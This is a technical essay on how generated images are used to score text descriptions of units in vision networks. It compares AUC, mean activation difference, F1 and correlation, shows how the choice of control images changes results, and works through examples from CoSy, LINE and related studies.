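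Abstract descriptions are more likely to fail because they are hard to draw. MILAN, the captioning method trained on human descriptions, produces phrases such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", and it scored close to chance on CoSy. Kopf and colleagues think the difficulty of drawing such phrases contributed a good deal to the low scores. They add that an explanation should be understandable to humans, so a phrase that is hard to draw may also be a poor explanation. That is a reasonable objection to "similar patterns", but not to "white areas", which anyone can understand and which may accurately describe some units. A low score for "white areas" is weak evidence against it until someone has checked that the images contain white areas. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that their generator could not draw "weighted axis", and point out that such failures are easy to spot because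 LINE keeps the images.

Ambiguous words cause a related problem. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin found words, including "convertible" and "landing", for which the generators seemed to depict only one meaning. A description that uses such a word in its other sense will fail however accurate it is. Adding a definition to the prompt does not always fix this. Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues (2025), in *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?*, added one for "landscape" in the sense of an extensive mental viewpoint, and use the result to show that the meaning a generator usually gives a word can override the definition.

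Finally, the images may show the right thing in a style that the network does not handle well. This seems to be a minor problem for common objects. Kopf and colleagues compared the activations of 50 output units in each of four ImageNet classifiers on generated images and real photographs of the same class. The generated images activated the units slightly more, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes.

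The gap is larger for unusual kinds of image. Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, for which the generator produced pictures with the wrong perspective and texture. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 75.45% for this model and 84.40% for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. CLIP-Dissect's rates were 43.16% and 56.90%. Style is probably only one cause of the lower rates. The same mismatch may also have made the descriptions worse, and the rates don't show how much each contributed.

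Zaigrajew and colleagues separated the two effects by changing LINE's generator. LINE normally uses SDXL to search for descriptions, and CoSy uses it to test them. When they switched LINE to FLUX, whose images look more cinematic, and left CoSy unchanged, the CoSy scores dropped. On a second measure, which uses only real photographs, the two versions of LINE did about equally well. The descriptions found with FLUX were therefore probably no worse, but scored lower on CoSy because its test images came from a different generator.

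## What AUC and mean activation difference measure

Many tests with generated images report the AUC, the mean activation difference (MAD) or both, rather than sufficiency or any other rate, because AUC and MAD don't need a threshold for calling a unit active. A description can score high on both and still leave out most of what activates the unit.

### The two formulas

Write *a* for the unit's activation on a control image and *b* for its activation on a concept image. With *n* control images and *m* concept images there are *n* × *m* pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation. Ties count as half:

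AUC = (pairs with *b* > *a* + ½ × pairs with *b* = *a*) / (*n* × *m*)

The MAD compares averages instead. In the version that Kopf and colleagues use for CoSy, it is

MAD = (mean of *b* − mean of *a*) / standard deviation of *a*

The standard deviation measures how far activations on control images typically lie from their mean. A MAD of 2 means that the mean activation on concept images is two of these standard deviations above the mean activation on control images.

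AUC and MAD are easy to calculate for the dog-and-cat unit from the 10,000-image example if its activation is always 0 or 1. For the description "dog", 90 of the 100 concept images activate the unit, as do 188 of the 9,900 controls, which are all the images without dogs. Pairing each dog image with each control gives 990,000 pairs. The dog image has the higher activation in 90 × 9,712 = 874,080 of them, and another 114,040 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (874,080 + 57,020) / 990,000, or 0.94. The average activation is 0.90 on dog images and 0.019 on controls. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation on controls, 0.136, gives a MAD of about 6.5.

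The formula that Kopf and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, and would put this AUC at 0.88. The difference hardly matters for a unit whose activation varies continuously, because exact ties are rare. But sparse autoencoder features are zero on most images, so ties are common and the difference is large. If such a feature is active on 1% of images regardless of what they show, a random description should score 0.5, but it would score about 0.01 without half credit for ties.

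### A better description with nearly the same AUC

"Dog or cat" is clearly a better description of this unit than "dog". The table compares the two descriptions, again using all the images that do not fit each one as its controls.

| Description | Sufficiency | Necessity | AUC | MAD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.941 | 6.5 | 0.48 |
| dog or cat | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.945 | 8.9 | 0.75 |

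F1 is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

For a unit that is either on or off, the AUC equals the unweighted average of sufficiency and specificity. The better description leaves sufficiency at 0.90 and raises specificity from 0.981 to 0.990, so the AUC rises by only about 0.005. The 90 cats that activate the unit barely affect the specificity of "dog", but they greatly lower its necessity, which F1 includes and the AUC does not. If sufficiency and specificity stay the same, the AUC is the same whether a concept appears in half of all images or in one in a thousand, while F1 changes.

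The MAD does rise, from 6.5 to 8.9, mainly because the cat photographs are no longer controls, which narrows the spread of the controls' activations. In CoSy they would still be controls, because Kopf and colleagues compare all descriptions of a unit with the same validation photographs, including any that fit the description. If all 10,000 photographs are controls and 90% of the generated images activate the unit, "dog", "cat" and "dog or cat" all have an AUC of 0.936 and a MAD of 5.3.

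With fixed controls, the control mean and standard deviation are constants for each unit, so the MAD ranks a unit's descriptions in the same order as their average activation on the concept images. Zaigrajew and colleagues use this average to guide the search in LINE, partly because it needs no controls and partly because they found that the AUC "frequently saturates".

### Saturation, outliers and skewed activations

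Saturation means that many descriptions score so close to 1 that the AUC can no longer distinguish them. When Kopf and colleagues tested output units with the correct class names, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 in all four classifiers. Much worse descriptions can score as high. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and barely responds to the rest, and its description names only one of the 20. If the controls are the 50,000 validation photographs, only the 1,000 from those 20 classes activate the unit about as strongly as the concept images do, and their activations are higher in about half of the comparisons. The AUC is therefore 0.99, although only 5% of the photographs that strongly activate the unit fit the description.

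The MAD has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish descriptions at this level, but a few extreme values can determine the result. Suppose 49 of 50 concept images leave a unit at 0 and one activates it at 50, giving an average of 1. If a tenth of the controls have an activation of 1 and the others 0, the control mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the MAD is 3. That would be a respectable score in CoSy's benchmark, even though the description failed on 49 of 50 images. The AUC is 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Kopf and colleagues chose this pair of scores partly because the AUC is stable to outliers.

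An outlier among the controls has the opposite effect. If every concept image has an activation of 2 and 1,000 controls are distributed as before, the MAD is 6.3. If one control photograph instead has an activation of 100, the standard deviation grows to about 3.2 and the MAD falls to 0.57, while the AUC only drops from 1 to 0.999. This is an extreme case, but activations are often heavily skewed, with most images near zero and a long tail of strong responses, so the standard deviation may depend mostly on a few photographs.

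Skew also makes the MAD hard to compare between units. Consider two units that are always either on or off:

- One is active on half of its concept images and on one control in 10,000. Its MAD is 50 and its AUC is 0.75.
- The other is active on all its concept images and on one control in ten. Its MAD is 3 and its AUC is 0.95.

The first has the higher MAD because it is rarely active on controls, which makes their standard deviation tiny. If a sparse feature is inactive on every control, the standard deviation is zero and the MAD is undefined. Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in range between units, but not differences in the shape of their distributions. Kopf and colleagues used the correct class names for both networks, so the descriptions were equally correct, but the average MAD was 6.5 for ResNet-18 and 13.1 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes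 an image as patches).

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, instead divide the average activation on generated images by the unit's highest activation on any photograph in the collection. The result is easy to interpret, since 1 means that generated images activate the unit as strongly as the best photograph. However, it depends on that one photograph, and for the dog-and-cat unit it would be 0.90 for "dog", "cat" and "dog or cat" alike. Because a unit may respond strongly to many prompts, they also compute the AUC against random images and treat values near 1 as a sign of strong specificity. The example with 20 classes shows how limited that specificity can be.

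### CoSy's benchmark

Kopf and colleagues used both scores to compare MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on six networks. For each network, they drew 50 random units from the second-to-last layer and averaged the scores of the units' descriptions. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the MAD.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
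| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN comes last on both AUC and MAD on all six networks. The order of the other two methods depends on the score. INVERT beats CLIP-Dissect by AUC on four networks, ties on one and loses on one, but CLIP-Dissect leads by MAD on five of the six.

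Kopf and colleagues note that the AUC may favour INVERT, because INVERT selects the label with the highest AUC. INVERT computes the AUC on labelled photographs and CoSy computes it on generated images, but the formula is the same. CLIP-Dissect starts from the photographs that activate a unit most, so it may be more likely to find something that activates the unit very strongly, which would raise its MAD.

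The disagreement deserves little weight because most of the gaps are small. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96 have standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06 across units, so with 50 units, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.01. The gap in AUC is large only for the two vision transformers, and there the two measures agree. INVERT scores higher on both measures for ViT-B/16, and CLIP-Dissect scores higher on both for DINO ViT-S/8.

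Zaigrajew and colleagues later ran CoSy on 100 units per network, and both methods scored lower on the networks that appear in both studies. The AUC ranking also reversed on the ResNet-50 trained on Places365, with CLIP-Dissect at 0.89 and INVERT at 0.84. So a lead of a few hundredths in AUC is weak evidence that one method describes units better than another.

Kopf and colleagues separately compared the layers of ResNet-18 and found that scores generally rose towards the output, more clearly for the MAD than for the AUC. They conclude that descriptions are better in later layers. That may well be right, but the shape of the activations also changes between layers, which alone can change the MAD.

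### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. Their idea is that a correct description should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. They start from a unit and a list of labels that record, for each image, whether it shows the concept that best fits the unit. They then damage the labels in two ways:

- **Missing-labels test.** Each positive label has a 50% chance of being deleted. The remaining labels stand for a description that is too narrow, as if "dog" now covered only half of all dogs.
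- **Extra-labels test.** Random images without the concept receive positive labels until there are about twice as many as before. This stands for a description that is too broad.

Scores run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and a unit counts as a success if its score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if over 90% of units are successes in both tests, for real units and for simulated ideal ones.

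The real units come from eight settings in vision and language models, and include output units, hidden units and probes trained to detect a concept. The correct concept for a hidden unit is unknown, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest intersection over union (IoU). The ideal units match their concept perfectly and differ only in how common it is, from about half of all inputs down to one in 10,000.

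The table shows the percentage of successes for 18 scores, with real units before ideal units. "Recall" and "precision" are necessity and sufficiency here.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99 / 100 | 0 / 0 | no |
| Precision | 46 / 0 | 100 / 100 | no |
| F1 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | yes |
| IoU | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | yes |
| Accuracy | 24 / 60 | 70 / 70 | no |
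| Balanced accuracy | 99 / 100 | 54 / 60 | no |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64 / 60 | 100 / 100 | no |
| AUC | 95 / 100 | 59 / 60 | no |
| Inverse AUC (the AUC in CoSy) | 53 / 60 | 100 / 100 | no |
| Correlation | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88 / 100 | 60 / 44 | no |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64 / 67 | 49 / 44 | no |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80 / 100 | 60 / 20 | no |
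| Cosine similarity | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | yes |
| WPMI (used by MILAN to choose descriptions) | 96 / 100 | 59 / 100 | borderline |
| MAD | 60 / 60 | 99 / 100 | no |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 | yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99 / 100 | 96 / 89.5 | borderline |

CoSy's AUC compares the activations of concept images and controls, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "Inverse AUC". What they call "AUC" compares the labels of active and inactive images, and the two metrics fail opposite tests.

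CoSy's AUC and the MAD both have success rates above 99% on extra labels, so they reliably penalise a description that is too broad. This assumes that the concept images cover everything the description names, which may not hold if a generator prompted with "animal" produces mostly dogs. On missing labels, their success rates for real units are only 53% and 60%, so they don't reliably penalise a description that is too narrow.

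Suppose a perfect dog unit is active on exactly the 100 dog images in a set of 10,000. Deleting half the dog labels moves 50 of those images into the controls, which then number 9,950. The AUC falls from 1 to 0.9975, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. If only 10 images show dogs, the AUC falls by just 0.00025, but F1 still falls to 0.67. In general, if a share *p* of the images show the concept, deleting half the labels lowers the AUC by *p* / (2 × (2 − *p*)), or roughly *p* / 4 when the concept is rare. If 100 images without dogs are wrongly labelled as dogs instead, the unit is inactive on half of the 200 labelled images, and the AUC falls to 0.75 however rare dogs are.

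This also explains the 60% for ideal units, since the drop exceeded 0.001 at three of the five frequencies but not at the other two, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Real units show the same pattern. CoSy's AUC succeeded on missing labels only 21% of the time for an ImageNet classifier's output units, some of which stand for groups of classes, and 100% of the time for units that detect bird attributes, each present in at least 5% of the photographs.

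The threshold of 0.001 is arguably arbitrary, and a drop of 0.00025 would count under a lower one. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 0.0001, and successes for the ImageNet output units rose from 21% to 78%, still short of a pass. Drops this small would be useless in a test with generated images, because a new random seed alone can change the AUC by more. With CoSy's fixed controls there may be no drop at all, because naming fewer of the things that activate a unit does not change the control group.

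Nobody describes a unit as "a random half of all dogs", so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, replacing a concept with its largest subcategory or its smallest broader category. CoSy's AUC succeeded in 54% of the missing labels tests and 96% of the extra labels tests, close to its results with random labels.

Their MAD also differs from CoSy's because they do not divide by the standard deviation of the controls. This could matter when the controls change with the description, as the rise from 6.5 to 8.9 suggests. CoSy's controls are fixed, so dividing by their standard deviation cannot change which of two descriptions scores higher, and the weakness remains.

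Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it stops working when a constant is added to a unit's activations, even though this doesn't change what the unit detects. They prefer ordinary correlation, which does not have this problem.

### Why labels taken from prompts are incomplete

Replacing the AUC with F1 and keeping the rest of the experiment is difficult because a test with generated images has no complete set of labels. The test treats an image as a dog image if it was generated from a prompt for a dog, and treats every other image as a control. Some of the control photographs may also show dogs, in which case their positive labels are in effect missing.

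Suppose a researcher tests the perfect dog unit with 50 generated dogs and the 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show real dogs. The unit is active on exactly the 150 images of dogs, but only the 50 generated ones have a positive label. The apparent necessity is therefore 0.33 and the apparent F1 is 0.50, although the description is exactly right. The apparent F1 also depends on how many dogs the researcher generates, and would rise to 0.91 with 500.

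The AUC is 0.995 in both cases, because 100 unlabelled dogs make little difference among 10,000 controls. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this is why researchers who take labels from prompts have mostly used scores that fail the missing-labels test. Insensitivity to missing labels is useful when the labels are incomplete, but it also means that the score doesn't distinguish a unit's response to unlabelled dogs, which fits the description, from a response to cats, which doesn't.

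### Measuring the two rates on different images

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring sufficiency on generated images and necessity on existing ones, and combining the two as F1. For the dog-and-cat unit, a researcher would generate images of dogs and find that about 90% activate it. The researcher would then collect the 278 photographs that activate the unit, have people or a model check them for dogs, and find that 90 show dogs. The resulting F1 is 0.48, the same as in the earlier table. Only those 278 photographs need labels, instead of all 10,000.

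Huang and colleagues had already combined the rates in this way for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They measured sufficiency on newly written sentences and necessity on existing text. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. The average F1 was 0.56 for 300 descriptions, compared with 0.00 when they paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions did far better than chance but were far from fully accurate.

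For vision units, F1 combines sufficiency measured on generated images with necessity measured on photographs, so it is not the F1 of any single collection. If the unit responds more strongly to generated dogs than to photographed ones, sufficiency and F1 will both be too high for photographs. It therefore makes sense to report sufficiency and necessity alongside F1.

Another remedy is to ignore the prompts and have a separate model score how well the description fits each image. Zaigrajew and colleagues and Bouanani and colleagues both do this on real photographs with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and correlate its scores with the unit's activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues added this measure partly because neither the AUC nor the MAD passes both sanity checks, and LINE's descriptions have a high AUC but a low correlation. This approach avoids incomplete labels but depends on SigLIP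 recognising the concept.

### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes both checks when the images are a fair sample. To save money, many researchers instead use top-and-random sampling, in which half of the test inputs are those that activate the unit most and the other half are random. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs of each kind, correlation passed the extra-labels check for only 60% of real units, down from almost 100%. With this sampling, correlation often fails to penalise a description that is too broad, which is the opposite of the weakness in CoSy's scores.

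Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem using a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The top texts all contain "2000" and fit the description, so the mistake appears only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one in 1,000 texts contains "2001", the chance that any of five random texts does is about 0.5%. The description will almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong. GPT-4's scores for the GPT-2 XL neurons came from five top and five random texts. Among the 300 descriptions, all of which had scored at least 0.8, the correlation between this score and F1 was −0.1.

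Chiaburu and colleagues use the same sampling for sparse autoencoder features in vision models. A language model writes a description from captions of five strongly activating images. It then predicts the feature's activation on each patch of five other top images and five random ones, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Suppose a feature responds only to black cats but is described as "cat". If 1% of photographs show a cat of another colour, five random photographs will include one only about 5% of the time. Images generated from "cat" would reveal the mistake much faster, if they included cats of other colours.

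Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can oversample strongly activating images and still pass the extra-labels test if they correct for it, for example by giving those images less weight.

### Combining scores with opposite weaknesses

F1 passes both tests, although it is the harmonic mean of two rates that each fail one. In an appendix, Oikarinen and colleagues combined six other pairs in the same way. The table gives the percentage of successes on missing labels, then on extra labels, for two sets of real units.

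| Pair (their names) | Output units of ViT-B/16 | Hidden units of ResNet-50 | Ideal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and inverse AUC | 96 / 100 | 89 / 100 | pass |
| Balanced and inverse balanced accuracy | 100 / 100 | 91 / 100 | pass |
| Recall and AUC | 97 / 20 | 100 / 17 | fail |
| Recall and inverse AUC | 97 / 100 | 100 / 87 | pass |
| Precision and balanced accuracy | 92 / 100 | 64 / 100 | pass |
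| Precision and inverse balanced accuracy | 49 / 100 | 47 / 100 | fail |

A pair of scores usually works if one detects missing labels and the other detects extra ones. Combining two scores with the same weakness, such as recall and AUC, does not remove that weakness. Only balanced and inverse balanced accuracy exceed 90% throughout. Oikarinen and colleagues call for a more thorough study before anyone relies on these combinations.

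All the successful pairs still need labelled photographs. In CoSy, for example, one could add the other version of the AUC, which compares how often active and inactive images show the concept. But calculating it requires knowing which of the activating photographs show dogs, and the prompts do not provide this information.

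## How the choice of control images changes the result

AUC and MAD compare two sets of images, so changing the controls can change both scores even if the unit and the concept images stay the same. The dog-and-cat unit is active on 90 of 100 dogs, 90 of 100 cats and 98 of the 9,800 other photographs. The table gives the scores for the description "dog" against five sets of controls.

| Controls | Share of controls that activate the unit | AUC | MAD |
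|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 photographs without dogs or cats | 1% | 0.945 | 8.9 |
| 9,900 photographs without dogs | 1.9% | 0.94 | 6.5 |
| Half cats, half photographs without dogs or cats | 45.5% | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 100 cats | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
| The 278 photographs that activate the unit | 100% | 0.45 | undefined |

The description "dog" scores no better than one unrelated to the unit when the control images are cats, for the same reason that its specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.10 when measured on cats alone.

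In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) labelled hidden neurons in InceptionV3, an image classifier, after training it to recognise scenes. They tested each label on images of the concept from the web. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" was active on 80% of the skyscraper images and 69.9% of the other images, and the difference in activation was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Without the other images for comparison, the 80% would have suggested good sufficiency. Treated as simply on or off, this neuron would have an AUC of about 0.55.

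The AUC for a mixed set of controls is the average of the AUCs for its parts, weighted by size. Cats make up only 1% of the photographs without dogs, so they hardly lower the overall AUC. Random controls therefore weight each possible confusion by how common it is in the collection, which may have little to do with how much it matters for the description.

### Random photographs

Random photographs differ from a generated image of a dog in almost every way, including subject, background, colour, framing and origin. A high score against them rules out that the unit is active on most images and makes it unlikely that the description is unrelated to the unit, but it does not show which of these differences activates the unit.

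Random control images also differ between collections. ImageNet photographs usually centre on an object, while Places365 photographs show whole scenes. A unit that responds to any single large object would therefore separate generated images of coffee mugs from Places365 photographs more easily than from ImageNet photographs. Comparing CoSy scores between an object network and a scene network thus changes the controls as well as the network.

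Some random controls may show the concept itself. Kopf and colleagues checked whether this matters by repeating their test of output units without the photographs of each unit's own class. The AUC stayed at 0.98 for ResNet-18 and 0.99 for the other three classifiers. The MAD rose slightly:

| Classifier | MAD with the unit's class among the controls | MAD without it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.46 | 6.59 |
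| DenseNet161 | 7.11 | 7.33 |
| GoogLeNet | 7.74 | 8.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 13.12 | 14.7 |

One class of 1,000 is 0.1% of the controls, so even if all its photographs activated the unit more than every generated image, the AUC would fall by only about 0.001.

The changes in MAD are also close to what arithmetic predicts. Let *p* be the share of controls that show the concept and *d* the MAD without them. If those photographs activate the unit about as much as the generated images do, and vary about as much as the other controls, then

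MAD with the concept among the controls = (1 − *p*) × *d* / √(1 + *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*²)

With *p* = 0.001, this gives 6.45, 7.13, 7.76 and 13.3 for the four classifiers. The change is largest for ViT-B/16 because a few very strong control responses increase the standard deviation most for that model.

The same formula shows that the result would not hold for a broad concept. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so at least a tenth of the controls show dogs. A perfect dog unit that responds equally to real and generated dogs therefore cannot have an AUC above 0.95 or a MAD above 3, however strongly it responds. For a perfect pug unit, the limits are 0.9995 and about 32. With these controls, a correct description of a broad unit scores lower than a correct description of a narrow one. Kopf and colleagues could not have found this in their check because each of their output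 units stands for a single class.

Removing control images that show the concept solves the problem, but for a free-text description such as "curly dense coat", a person or another model would first have to look through the photographs to find them.

### The unit's strongest photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, use the same two scores with very different controls. They study feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step based on a unit's responses, without a text description. For each of 90 hidden neurons in ResNet-50, they compared the resulting images with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most.

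| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Fourier | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |

When the controls are the 50 photographs that activate a neuron most, an AUC of 0.26 means that MACO's images usually activate the neuron less than those photographs do. They may still activate it more than nearly every other photograph. An AUC of 0.5 is a demanding standard here, because the synthetic images have to match the top 50 photographs to reach it. In CoSy, by contrast, an AUC of 0.26 would mean that a description is worse than a random one.

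The standard would be even harder to meet for images generated from a description. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, and more strongly to some dogs than to others. A collection of 50,000 photographs contains 1,000 dogs, and generated dogs activate the unit exactly as photographed ones do. Only one generated dog in 20 will activate the unit more strongly than the weakest of the top 50 photographs, and that one will, on average, exceed about half of the 50. The AUC against the top 50 is therefore 0.025, although the description is right and the generator is perfect. Against all 50,000 photographs, the same generated dogs have an AUC of 0.99.

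When the controls are the photographs that activate the unit most, most of them also show the concept if the description is right, so comparing synthetic images with them can't test whether the unit responds specifically to the concept. The comparison can still reveal that the synthetic images lack something the top photographs have. For example, if generated images of curly coats activate a neuron much less than its top photographs do, the generated images might be missing a dog's face. The top photographs might also just be extreme cases, so typical photographs of the concept, where they exist, would be a fairer comparison.

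### Generated images against photographs

When the concept images are generated and the controls are photographs, the two sets differ in how the images were made as well as in how often they show the concept. A unit that detects some typical trait of generated images would therefore pass the test for almost any description.

Kopf and colleagues found that output units were slightly more active on generated images than on photographs of the same class, but Sen Sarma and colleagues found the opposite in the last hidden layer of InceptionV3, which has 64 neurons. For each of 793 photographs, they generated one image from a text list of the scene and its objects, and another from both the list and the photograph. They then tested neurons whose label matched an object in the photograph. The photograph activated the neuron more than the generated image did in 65.7% of comparisons when the image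 was made from text alone, and in 74.0% when it was made from both. On average, 42 of the 64 neurons were less active on the images made from text alone than on the photographs, and 53 were less active on the images made from both, although some differences were tiny.

The paper also reports much higher figures, 95.9% and 92.4%, for neurons that were close to their maximum on the photograph. This selection favours photographs because a neuron near its maximum on one picture will usually be less active on the next, whether that picture is photographed or generated. Testing a second photograph of a similar scene would have shown how much of the drop comes from the selection.

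Poor image quality does not seem to explain the whole effect. Medium JPEG compression and mild blurring of the photographs did not fully reproduce the pattern, though strong blurring came closer.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical. Kopf and colleagues generated close-ups of a single object, which probably show it larger and more clearly than an average photograph does. Sen Sarma and colleagues asked for whole rooms containing a list of objects, and the generator may have omitted some or made them small. If so, part of the drop comes from missing or small objects rather than from how generated images look. Output units and hidden units may also respond differently.

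When the control images are photographs, wrong descriptions score too high if the unit is more active on generated images in general, and correct descriptions score too low if it is less active on them.

The first error seems small on average for output units in Kopf and colleagues' test of random descriptions. The mean AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49 for the four classifiers, but the standard deviation across units was 0.21 to 0.23. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one random description in six scores above 0.7. Some of these probably describe something related to the unit's class, while others may score high because of how the images look.

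Tests of language models have a similar problem. In one, a language model reads an explanation and decides whether the marked words in a text fit it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that a rule can ignore the explanation and still reach a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The rule only counts the marked words, given the number marked in the negative examples. It works because the software that built the test marked positive and negative examples differently. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the explanation. For generated images, a comparable baseline is the score of unrelated descriptions on the same unit, with the same controls.

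### Controls from the same generator

The simplest remedy is to generate the controls with the same generator, template and settings as the test images, changing only the concept. For "coffee mug", the controls could be realistic close-ups of tennis balls, submarines and other things.

A unit that responds to blurred backgrounds might be active on 80% of generated close-ups and on 10% of photographs. The explanations "coffee mug", "tennis ball" and "submarine" would all have an AUC of 0.85 if the control images were photographs, but 0.50 if they were generated close-ups of other things. For a unit that responds to coffee mugs, "coffee mug" would score well with both kinds of control.

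Researchers can get these controls without generating more images. A researcher who tests 50 descriptions with 50 images each already has 2,450 images of other concepts to use as controls for each description. But some of those concepts may overlap with the description being tested. If "pug" and "fur" are among the other descriptions, their images will lower the score of "dog" for a dog unit, so the researcher should remove them or report them separately.

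Generated controls fix false successes better than false failures. If a unit's activation is lower by the same amount on all generated images, the difference cancels out. But many units' activations can't go below zero. If the controls are already at zero and the generated images of dogs activate the unit weakly or not at all, the controls can't correct for the generator's effect, and "dog" will still score too low. Photographs of the concept can reveal this. Where they exist, the clearest design uses four sets: photographs with and without the concept, and generated images with and without it. Comparing the two sets of photographs shows the effect of the concept without the generator, and comparing the two sets without the concept shows the effect of the generator.

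Generated controls also have a narrower range than photographs. They share the generator's biases and cover only the concepts named in the prompts. A score against them does not show how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs, so they work best alongside random photographs. They do not hold the rest of the picture constant either, since a generated image of a dog may include grass that an image of a submarine lacks.

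### Harder comparisons with people

Experiments with people provide further evidence that an easy contrast can make a unit seem better understood than it is. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units in nine models, with about 30 participants per unit.

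In the main experiment, the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations on ImageNet. Participants who had seen photographs as examples chose correctly about 80% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs for two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it from CLIP. In the least extreme version, the stronger photograph was at the 99th percentile, so about 12,800 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million photographs activated the unit more.

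This small change sharply reduced accuracy, to near chance when the examples were feature visualisations instead of photographs. The team tested the 95th and 85th percentiles only with photographs, and accuracy fell further there. Units that people predicted well in the easy version did not reliably score better than others in the harder ones, so the easy scores were a poor guide to which units people understood more generally.

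The new photographs may have activated the units for different reasons than the examples did, which would make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distributions of activations, a possible sign of this problem, and found none. That makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a unit can respond to two different things with similar strength.

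The participants judged example images rather than text descriptions, but the comparison has the same structure as the AUC. It is easier when the control image comes from the bottom of the unit's activation range. Most random photographs fall near the bottom for a selective unit, so a high AUC against them is closer to success on the easy version of the participants' task than on the harder ones.

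*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task by replacing the participants with a model that measures how similar two images look. Its scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. But the new photographs again came from the extremes, so these scores also measure performance on the easy comparison.

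The weakly activating images can even reveal the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about what activates the unit. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently because they could eliminate the photograph that looked like the weakly activating examples.

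Measuring each model from its own baseline changed which one seemed easier to interpret. ResNet-50 had scored 83% in the original study and ViT-B/32 80%, but ViT-B/32 gained more over its baseline, about 27 percentage points against 23. As with Chen's word-counting rule, the raw scores included some success that did not come from understanding the unit.

### How many controls to use and what to report

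The number of random controls matters less for the AUC than one might expect. For a unit that is either on or off, with sufficiency *s* on *m* concept images and a share *f* of *n* controls active, the standard error of the AUC is

½ × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *m* + *f* × (1 − *f*) / *n*)

When *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.019, 50 dog images give a standard error of 0.023 with 50 random controls and 0.021 with 9,900. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the dog images, so generating more of them would reduce it more than adding controls would.

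The MAD needs many more controls because a few images that activate the unit can determine the standard deviation of the whole control set. With 50 random controls, there is a 38% chance that none activates the dog-and-cat unit, which leaves the MAD undefined. With 1,000, about 19 will activate it, and the MAD will typically still be off by about 11%, or 0.7 for a true value of 6.5.

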